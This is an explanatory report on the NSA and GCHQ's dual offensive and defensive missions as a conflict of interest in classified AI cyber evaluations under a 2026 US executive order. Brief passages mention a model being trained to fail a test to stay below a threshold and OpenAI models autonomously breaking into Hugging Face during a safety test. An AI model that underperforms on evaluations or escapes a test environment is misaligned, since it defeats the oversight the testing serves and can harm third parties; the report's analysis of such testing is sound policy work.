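# The offensive and defensive missions of intelligence agencies as a conflict of interest in AI cyber evaluation

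## What are the two missions, and why does one agency hold both?

The National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain are their countries' signals intelligence agencies, which means they gather intelligence by intercepting communications or entering computer systems. Both agencies also protect their own governments' codes, networks and computers against this kind of intrusion. These two jobs make up the dual mission.

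Governments have recently begun to test how well AI models can hack, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help both defenders and attackers. Since June 2026, the director of the NSA has held the deciding role in the US government's classified test. Whether an agency that also attacks networks can judge these models neutrally depends first on what its two missions are and how often they conflict.

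### A flaw in a router

Suppose that hospitals, small firms and town councils in the agency's own country use the same popular router, the box that connects a home or office to the internet, as the foreign ministry of a rival state. The router's login page contains a programming mistake that lets anyone who types in a name longer than the programmer expected take control of the device without a password. Such a mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. As long as the router's maker does not know about the flaw, and so has no patch (a corrective update) to offer, the flaw is also called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. A vulnerability does no harm until somebody works out exactly what to type and what to do once inside. The resulting working code or procedure is an exploit.

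Now suppose that an analyst at the agency finds the mistake. Her colleagues on the defensive side want to tell the company that same afternoon, because any criminal or foreign spy who also finds the mistake could attack every hospital with that router. Her colleagues on the intelligence side want to keep it secret, because an exploit would let them read the foreign ministry's traffic, perhaps for years. The company can't patch only the hospitals' routers, because it publishes one update for all its customers, and the ministry's technicians will install it too. Keeping the mistake secret leaves the hospitals at risk, and nobody can measure that risk at the time because the agency doesn't know who else has found the mistake.

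As a compromise, the agency could quietly protect the government networks in its care and tell nobody else about the flaw. The exploit would still work on other systems, but the hospitals would remain vulnerable.

### The NSA and US Cyber Command

The NSA is part of both the US Department of War and the US intelligence community. It describes its field as cryptology, a term it uses for both signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and adds that it "enables computer network operations". In a recruiting notice, *National Security Agency*, it promises "a strong offense and a steadfast defense". It describes the offence as collecting and processing foreign signals, and the defence as keeping adversaries away from classified information.

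The legal core of the defensive mission is narrower than this language might suggest. It is to protect "national security systems", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defines as the computer systems that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. President Trump renewed the rules for these systems in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, the memorandum makes the NSA's director the "national manager" for them. In that role, the director oversees their cryptographic standards, evaluates their security, and can issue emergency directives to other agencies when a serious vulnerability comes up. The NSA also works to protect the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the armed forces.

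The hospital with the faulty router falls outside the NSA's primary defensive duty. Civilian networks are mainly the responsibility of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has no espionage mission. The NSA does publish security advice that anyone can follow, often jointly with CISA. But when the NSA weighs the value of an exploit against the danger of leaving a flaw open, much of the danger falls on people it has no primary duty to protect.

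The NSA has changed how it separates the two missions several times. About a decade ago it tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations in a reorganisation known as NSA21. In 2019 it set up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which, according to the NSA's *FAQ* (2019), "unifies NSA's foreign intelligence and cyber defense missions". The defenders were to use what the spies had learned about foreign hackers.

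That structure now seems likely to be replaced. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported from unnamed sources that centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence would replace the existing directorates. The sources expected the agency's elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, to move to the global intelligence centre, and a former official expected all five centres to be fully working by January. In the same report, current and former officials called NSA21 a failure that mainly produced bureaucratic confusion. The NSA did not comment. In October, Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, still described the plan as "reported" when covering a former director's qualified approval of it. If the plan goes through as described, the hackers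 and the defenders will work in different centres under different chiefs, but both chiefs will still answer to the same director.

That director is General Joshua Rudd, whom the Senate confirmed in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29. He also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts offensive and defensive cyber operations, a growing part of military campaigns, according to Reuters' *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*. Espionage and military attack differ in their aims. A spy who has entered the foreign ministry's router wants to stay there unnoticed, whereas a military commander may want to shut the router down on a chosen day, which would reveal the intrusion. But both need the flaw to stay open until then, so "offensive mission" covers both activities from here on.

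One officer has led both the NSA and Cyber Command since 2010, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". Cyber Command was new and borrowed the NSA's staff, infrastructure and expertise. The shared leadership was supposed to be temporary, but every attempt to end it has failed. MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* reports that Rudd called the arrangement "a very effective construct" at his nomination hearing and promised to keep its performance under review.

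### GCHQ, the NCSC and the National Cyber Force

In Britain, section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ both missions. It permits GCHQ to monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them. (The words "make use of" were added later.) It also gives GCHQ the task of advising the armed forces, government departments and other approved organisations on cryptography and the protection of information.

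The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* allows GCHQ to use the first function only for certain purposes, including national security and the country's economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people abroad. These purposes do not settle what to do about the router, because reading the ministry's traffic and securing the hospitals both serve national security. GCHQ has to choose, and section 4 of the Act puts its operations under the control of one Director.

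Most of the defensive work now happens in the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ. Its remit is much wider than the NSA's and would cover a British hospital with the faulty router. The NCSC says it helps "businesses, the public sector and individuals" to protect the devices and services they depend on, and it responds when attacks occur.

GCHQ's offensive work includes its part in the National Cyber Force, a partnership between defence and intelligence founded in 2020. National Cyber Force (2021) traces the force to an earlier National Offensive Cyber Programme. Its staff come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6, the foreign espionage service) and the ministry's science laboratory. The National Cyber Force's *About us* gives examples of its daily work, such as disrupting terrorist groups, protecting military deployments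 overseas and removing child sexual abuse material from public parts of the internet. The force's commander reports jointly to the Director of GCHQ and to a general at the Ministry of Defence. The head of GCHQ is responsible for both the force and the national cyber defence authority, but she shares control of the force with the military, so Britain has no exact counterpart to Rudd.

Britain's National Cyber Force does not confirm what happens in its operations, because doing so could help adversaries "to develop better defences", whereas the NCSC exists in large part to publish security advice that anyone can use. The National Cyber Force presents the two roles as compatible, since it counters attackers in cyberspace while the NCSC makes the country harder to attack. That is probably right for most operations. Disrupting a terrorist group's accounts, for example, need not make a British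 hospital any less safe. The roles conflict only when an operation depends on a flaw that British users share.

### Why the missions grew together, and why they collide

The missions were originally joined because both needed the same skills, and it made little sense to train two sets of mathematicians and keep them apart. The only way to tell whether a cipher is safe is to try to break it, and people who break foreign ciphers learn which mistakes to avoid when designing their own. Britain founded GCHQ's predecessor in 1919 with the public task of advising government departments on the security of their codes and the secret task of studying the codes of foreign powers.

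Finding the flaw in the router's software also takes the same skill and time whether the finder intends to fix it or exploit it. The work differs only afterwards, when someone either reports the flaw to the company or writes an exploit. The agencies still organise themselves around this overlap. A flyer from the NSA (2019) describes a single Research Directorate that develops techniques for both signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The agency's centre for protecting AI systems, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, advertises that it brings "a hacker mindset to defense".

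For much of the twentieth century, one agency could usually do both jobs in full, because governments mostly protected their secrets with special equipment that they built or bought for themselves. An American codebreaker who found a weakness in a Soviet cipher machine could exploit it for as long as it lasted without making American messages less safe, because no American office used that machine. The agency's defenders could also strengthen American machines without making Soviet messages more secure.

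Commercial technology ended that separation. Ministries, armies, banks and criminals across the world now buy the same phones, run the same operating systems and build websites in the same programming languages. A flaw that gives an agency access to a target's computer is therefore usually also present in computers at home, and patching it protects both.

A case from the autumn of 2026 shows how far the sharing goes. Researchers used AI to help find two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. On October 21 the NSA (2026) recommended urgent patching, citing the language's wide use, and joined the FBI and CISA in advising organisations that could not patch to take their systems offline. The NSA also used PHP. Its internal classified network failed in November, and CBS News's *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*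 cited several sources who traced the failure to the patching of PHP. The Director of National Intelligence said the same on television, though the agency described the outage as "scheduled routine maintenance". The defensive mission prevailed quickly in this case, but the choice was easy because the flaws threatened the agency's own network and most of the web. The router case is harder because the agency would gain from silence while others would bear most of the risk.

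### What an AI cyber evaluation decides

An AI cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems, and an evaluator uses it to judge the risk of releasing the model. The evaluator might give the model the router's software and ask it to find the mistake, then ask for a working exploit. A longer exercise might start the model on one machine in a simulated company network and test whether it can reach a protected server. The results are how many tasks the model completes, how long it takes, what it costs and how much human help it needs. The verdict is the conclusion the evaluator draws from those results, for example that the model crosses a threshold beyond which release is dangerous. Reaching a verdict takes a good deal of judgment, above all about how closely the exercise resembles a defended network in the real world.

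The verdict can affect whether the developer releases the model to the public, who gets access earlier or with fewer restrictions, and which safeguards come with it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos only to selected users because it feared the consequences of misuse for the economy and national security. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports Anthropic's estimate that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months. A verdict that is too lenient gives criminals a model that finds the flaw in the router for them, while one that is too severe keeps the model from people who would have used it to find and repair such flaws.

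### Structural conflict of interest

A judge has a structural conflict of interest when he stands to gain from one outcome of the case before him, whether or not he lets this influence him. Saying that someone has such a conflict therefore doesn't imply that he is dishonest.

Credit rating agencies have a familiar conflict of interest. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to grade the risk that it will fail to repay. If the company dislikes the grade, it can use another agency next time, so the agency profits from being generous. A given grade may still be right, since agencies also need a reputation for accuracy, and investors have relied on ordinary corporate ratings for decades under this arrangement. But before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The inaccurate grades were not enough to prove that commercial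 pressure was to blame, because the agencies' statistical models were also poor. Congressional investigators needed access to internal emails to document that pressure.

An agency with a dual mission is in a similar position to a credit rater when it tests AI models. The Decoder, citing a Politico report, quotes a former deputy commander of Cyber Command as saying that AI tools are becoming essential to both offensive and defensive operations. The agency therefore has a stake in who may use a powerful model and in what happens to the flaws the model can find. Unlike a paid credit rater, which plainly benefits from giving a higher grade, an intelligence agency might gain from a severe verdict in one case and a lenient one in another. The agency has a conflict of interest in both cases, but this does not prove bias. Proving bias would take evidence about particular verdicts, and no example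 of a biased verdict on an AI model has become public.

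## Who decides in the United States whether an AI model is too good at hacking?

The classified test in which the NSA's director has the deciding role comes from Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3, on testing, is about a page long, and readers disagree about exactly what the director decides.

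### The division of labour in section 3

Section 3 of the order puts three cabinet members in charge of building the test: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA, the civilian agency for network defence. The order names no chair. It gave the three 60 days, until August 1, to determine the threshold and develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a standard set of hacking tasks for scoring and comparing models.

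The three have to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce. The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The Secretary of Commerce acts through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of CAISI, the government's civilian AI testing centre. CAISI was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and in May it signed more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. EO 14409 gave CAISI only an advisory role, through NIST, in a test that others would build.

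Under the order, the final determination "shall be made by the Director of NSA", who must consult a slightly different group that does not include the Commerce Department. As written, the order gives CAISI no part in the determination, even as an adviser.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework for developers | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST |
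| Make "such a determination" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA, others from the Department of War as appropriate |
| Choose the trusted partners | Developers and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that could find the flaw in the hospitals' router. Under the voluntary framework, the developer can ask the government whether the model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners might include the router's maker or a hospital group, which could then repair flaws before criminals got the model.

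Under the order, the 30-day window ends at the limited release, and the public may not get the model until much later. News reports often describe the window as running up to the public release, as does *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

The order also instructs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models "where appropriate". A separate clearinghouse under the Treasury coordinates the repair of software flaws. A designation can therefore lead to wider defensive use of a model as well as tighter control.

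### What does the director determine?

The order first requires the three builders to "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated". If "such a determination" refers to determining that threshold, the director sets it, and somebody else could then apply it to each model. This reading fits the grammar better, because the threshold is the only thing anyone determines in the preceding sentence. It would also explain why the order singles out one of the three builders at this point, since agencies that share a task need to know whose view prevails when they disagree.

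But the phrase could also refer to the designation of a single model. A few lines later, the order lets developers engage the government "to determine whether" their models qualify. It doesn't name the official who decides, though the director of the NSA would be the natural candidate. Commentators disagree on this. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says the NSA sets the threshold, while Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) says the director decides which systems meet it. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes a designation "controlled by" the director, and Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects him to make the final decision on whether a given model meets the threshold.

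The difference affects how much a conflict of interest could influence the decision. A director who only sets the threshold has to choose it before he knows all the models that will exceed it, and it applies to every developer. If he also rules on individual models, he knows whose product he is judging and what his own agency could do with it.

The order also does not settle who decides when to share test results. It tells the three agencies to develop the benchmark, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which on a plain reading leaves the choice to all three together. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read it differently in a letter of June 26, writing that the order "empowered the NSA director to decide" when sharing is appropriate (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The text gives that reading little support but does not rule out such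 an arrangement. If the three agencies disagreed, the NSA would have a strong claim to make the final decision, because the results are classified and might reveal its methods.

### From a mandatory draft to a voluntary order

Alarm over Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April, led to the order. Mythos had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a possible order, and an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days with each model. The version he signed in June cut this to 30 days and made participation voluntary. National Law Review mentions internal disagreements over the timing of some provisions.

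Defense One describes months of internal government deliberation about the NSA's role in advancing American competitiveness in AI. CAISI had the experience of testing commercial models, but it was in a weak position that spring. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The signed order gives the NSA's director a larger role than either CAISI or the National Cyber Director. The National Cyber Director must be consulted at both stages, and CAISI's parent only at the first.

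### Can a designation stop a release?

Section 3 of the order ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers may stay out of the process, and the order sets no penalty for releasing a model that the director has designated. Just Security argues that Trump had no lawful alternative, because a compulsory permit would need a statute and the courts would quickly block one imposed without it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nonetheless argues that the order lays the foundation for a compulsory system, because it would give the government a way to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A later law could rely on that measure.

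But the ban on licensing applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026). Two weeks after the export controls began, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. The general release followed in July, after the administration agreed to it.

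The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these two cases that the review is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer will take the action against Anthropic as a threat. The think tank leans left and is hostile to Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as an involuntary approval system in practice. The Center for American Progress does accept that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

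We can't infer from either case how the director of the NSA will use his role, because both began before the benchmark was due and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. The NSA evidently did not control that decision, since parts of the agency, which was trying out Mythos, temporarily lost access to the newest version. But the administration has forced a model off the market once and could do so again based on a secret verdict from the NSA. In that case, the director's determination may matter far more than section 3 suggests.

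### CAISI stops publishing

Within days of the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Budd objects to this instruction in his letter, citing a Wall Street Journal report of June 9. He addressed the letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and copied General Rudd at the NSA.

Budd's argument was mostly about competition with China. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and had reported serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's open models. He wrote that American businesses could use such findings to avoid unsafe products and that outside researchers could build on them. He also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to allow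 CAISI to publish "to the extent possible".

This mild request seems to have had no effect. In November, AP reported that CAISI had still not resumed publication. The halt also means that outsiders who cannot see a classified verdict on a model can no longer compare the NSA's known actions with a civilian report on the same model. CAISI may still give its findings to other parts of the government, but then only officials can make the comparison.

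### The framework that nobody may read

On August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". He did not mention the benchmark, which had the same deadline. The Next Web describes the benchmark and the threshold as classified, and the framework as unclassified but unpublished. The official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

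Officials went through the framework at the White House the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Almost everything the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who described these meetings to reporters.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several offices take part in the review. They keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged the companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

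Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company might have to stop or restrict its internal use of an unreleased model while the government examined it. That would burden developers, but it would also reduce the risk from internal use, which most oversight proposals have missed.

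Under EO 14409, a model becomes covered because of its score on a hacking test, but the framework's reported definition adds conditions that no such test can measure, including whether the developer keeps the model closed. A review by several offices makes it less likely that the director of the NSA examines each model alone, though he could still make the final determination after the other offices report to him.

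The most important consequence is that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, even though the order contains no exception for them. According to Axios, the framework also expressly avoids restricting these models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later.

Nolan points out that the exclusion covers the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme would probably not have reached those companies anyway, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to lend an unreleased model to the NSA. The agency can download and test Chinese open-weight models after their release, as anyone can, but by then nobody can recall the copies. The effect on American developers of open-weight models is less certain. They face fewer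 hurdles than their closed competitors, but some fear that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval.

### How much of the test needs to be secret?

Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects to the order mainly because of its secrecy, but she also gives the main reason for classifying a benchmark, which is that adversaries who saw it could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also makes the test harder to game. A developer who knew the tasks in advance could train a model to solve them, or to fail them and stay below the threshold, and the score would then be a poor measure of the model's real ability.

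The tasks may also draw on what the agencies know about foreign hackers. In IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says that companies lack the government's view of security threats and its access to classified systems. A test that uses either would have to be at least partly secret.

Hickok objects to the lack of any outside check on how officials use the test. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot learn what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Even the engineers who built a model may not learn its test result if they lack a security clearance. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety,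 where agencies publish their criteria and courts or independent experts can later examine the records. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify American models for their use.

Some of her criticism goes beyond the text of the order. She writes that an intelligence agency will help decide who gets early access to the most capable models, whereas the order leaves that choice to developers and the federal government as a whole. The NSA may well take part, but the order does not require it. She also regards freedom of information requests as useless here, which is probably true for the classified benchmark. The framework, however, is unclassified, and Mitchell reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Hammond argues that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

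Other critics accept the secret benchmark and object only to the secret framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the test but "no good reason to hide how the program works". De Mooy cites American export rules as a precedent. For decades, the government has published the technical limits above which a product needs review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. She suggests similar public limits for AI, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

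Her comparison is limited because a manufacturer knows the length of its encryption key without running any test, whereas a model's hacking ability can't be determined from its specifications. A public screen could therefore warn a developer that a review was likely, but it could not predict the result. Chilson's distinction is still sound. Keeping the tasks secret protects the test, but that is no reason to hide the rules on who reviews a model, how long the review lasts and who may use the model next. If those rules were public, outsiders could check whether the NSA had followed its part of the procedure, even without seeing the scores.

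In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the administration to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The administration was still keeping it secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026).

### New names and a new task force

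On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the NSA's centre for protecting AI systems is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. The renaming does not change anyone's role under section 3.

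A change in CAISI's chain of command could matter more. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 12, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November two former officials told AP anonymously that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head at the time, and the head of NIST was filling in.

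Critics told AP that political appointees might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Either way, CAISI is becoming less useful as an independent check on the NSA. It has no espionage mission, so it lacks the NSA's conflict of interest, but a testing body that answers to the White House may come under political pressure.

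On October 4 Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton in charge of it. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence and oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* names three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

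Clayton said that the task force had 120 days from the announcement, or until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. The task force will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents that involve AI. Its charter, as described in the press, does not mention the NSA's determination under EO 14409, but its recommendations on the federal role could easily affect that determination. None of the four named leaders is from CISA or the Commerce Department. The task force might still recommend a larger civilian role, but Clayton and Michael would then be proposing to take power from an agency close to their own.

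Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that Michael, the task force's vice chair, promised on November 4 that it would publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies within "the next week or two". He presented the list as a way to build public confidence and to keep Congress from passing a law that could "kill the industry". Some members of Congress do want a new law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill introduced on November 10 would make the NSA's review mandatory.

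### Which developers take part?

Nolan reported in August that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the framework, but this does not show that any of them has handed over a model under it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, publicly described many conversations with leading developers. He did not name the developers or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational.

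Several developers have shown models to some part of the government before release. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6, and Forlini reports that Google did the same in July with a model built for cybersecurity. Both cases predate the framework, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their May agreements with CAISI.

The trusted partners' identities are also unknown. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether they might include foreign governments, and the British government did not answer Axios' questions. None of these accounts names a model that the NSA director has designated as covered, or one that he has examined and cleared.

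## Why would anyone want an agency that attacks to do the testing?

For decades, governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses before letting companies release them. De Mooy, who criticises the secrecy of the American framework, therefore accepts that a security review of AI models before release is reasonable in principle. Supporters of giving this review to the NSA or GCHQ can point to the agencies' skill at breaking into systems, their knowledge of foreign hackers, their secure facilities and their record as defenders.

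### Telling a dangerous skill from a good score

Suppose a model finds the mistake in the hospitals' router and writes an exploit that takes over the device one time in five and otherwise makes it crash and restart. On a test that allows ten attempts and counts any success, the model would pass about nine times in ten. But a hacker trying to enter a guarded foreign ministry probably wouldn't use this exploit, because a router that keeps crashing brings a technician to look at it. Someone who has run such operations would immediately see this problem, which a tester who reads only the score would miss.

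The same experience helps agencies spot abilities that tests undervalue. Much of a real intrusion is dull work, such as searching old files for passwords, working out which of several hundred machines holds the archive, and keeping the stolen traffic small enough to look ordinary. A model that can sustain this work may be more dangerous than one that solves clever puzzles. Intelligence agencies can also measure a model against real targets. Current and former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. A civilian tester has to build an imitation of such a network, which may not be close enough to the real one.

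Attackers' knowledge has helped civilians before. In the 1970s the NSA helped strengthen DES, a civilian encryption standard, against a method of attack that outside researchers had not yet discovered.

But skill at hacking is only part of what an evaluator needs. A model's performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that lets it run tools, keep notes and try again, so even an excellent hacker will underestimate a model if they give it a poor set-up. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that evaluators have to experiment with many set-ups to find a model's highest ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it guessed until something worked, or failed because the question was faulty.

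AI developers know the most about this side of the work. IBM quoted a LinkedIn post on EO 14409 in which OpenAI's Chris Lehane credited the companies with knowing how to test and safeguard their own systems. CAISI has some of this knowledge too. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

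Experience of espionage can also mislead testers, because the exploit that a spy would throw away is good enough for criminals. A gang that locks hospitals' files for ransom does not mind crashing routers. It can try the exploit on 10,000 of them and make its money from the 2,000 that open. People who have cleaned up after attacks on hospitals are best placed to explain this, so they belong on the testing team alongside the NSA's hackers.

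### What does a model add to what attackers can already do?

The danger of releasing a model depends on what attackers could do without it. If a foreign service's hackers already write router exploits in a day, a model that does it in an hour changes little for them, although it may change a great deal for a criminal who could never write one. An agency that intercepts foreign hackers' communications is best placed to know what they can already do, and it may even know where they are stuck. Suppose a hostile service has spent a year failing to get from hospitals' routers into their patient records, and a new model can do this. Releasing the model would give that service the one step it lacked, even if the model's overall score were unremarkable.

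This is probably the strongest argument, because no outsider can get the information independently. But the agency can pass on much of it. Without revealing how she knows, an NSA analyst could tell a security-cleared colleague at CAISI which step the foreign hackers cannot manage. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to draw on classified information from the intelligence agencies in this way and, with a larger budget, to help them decide what to collect about foreign AI projects. Some facts would still be too sensitive to share because they would identify the source, and the agency would keep its advantage on those.

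Knowledge of existing attackers is also less useful when the attacker is new. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they did so autonomously. Files on foreign hacking units would have helped little in predicting the break-in. The Institute for Progress describes the federal government as largely unprepared for Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 despite more than a year of warnings. CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. This criticism covers the whole government, though, and does not show what the NSA knew or whom it told.

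### Staff, chips and secure rooms

The Hugging Face break-in is also a good reason to test models somewhere secure. Signals intelligence agencies already have staff with security clearances and run networks cut off from the internet. Some tests can only happen there. The Institute for Progress gives the example of checking whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks contain flaws attackers could exploit.

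Civilian testers are short of staff and computing power. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that CAISI, as of May 2026, lacked the manpower, technical staff and access to computing power for rigorous testing. She was comparing CAISI with the big technology companies, not with the NSA, and thought that its new agreements with developers might help. Despite the shortage, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

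Later accounts support her view. Transformer reports that UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He added that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector. Congress had given the centre $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and estimates of what it needs go as high as ten times that amount.

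| Amount per year | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's funding for fiscal 2026 | FedScoop |
| About $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year government loan | Institute for Progress |
| $20 million | A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June | FedScoop |
| $26 million | Estimated cost of a minimal centre that runs basic evaluations | Institute for Progress |
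| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | Institute for Progress |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of doing all the work the administration has assigned to CAISI | Institute for Progress |
| Close to $100 million | Estimate by Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | FedScoop |

The administration prepared its $27 million request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. The bill would provide less because, as Transformer explains, a procedural rule caps what the committee may authorise.

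The intelligence agencies' advantage in facilities is smaller than it looks because their classified networks lacked the advanced chips that the newest models need. The Next Web reported that spy agencies had therefore been unable to fully install or test the latest AI tools. In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy such chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The NSA could instead use a model on the developer's own computers, and ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* lists this as one form of access. But then the agency's secure rooms would be much less of an advantage, and its secret test questions would pass through a company's machines.

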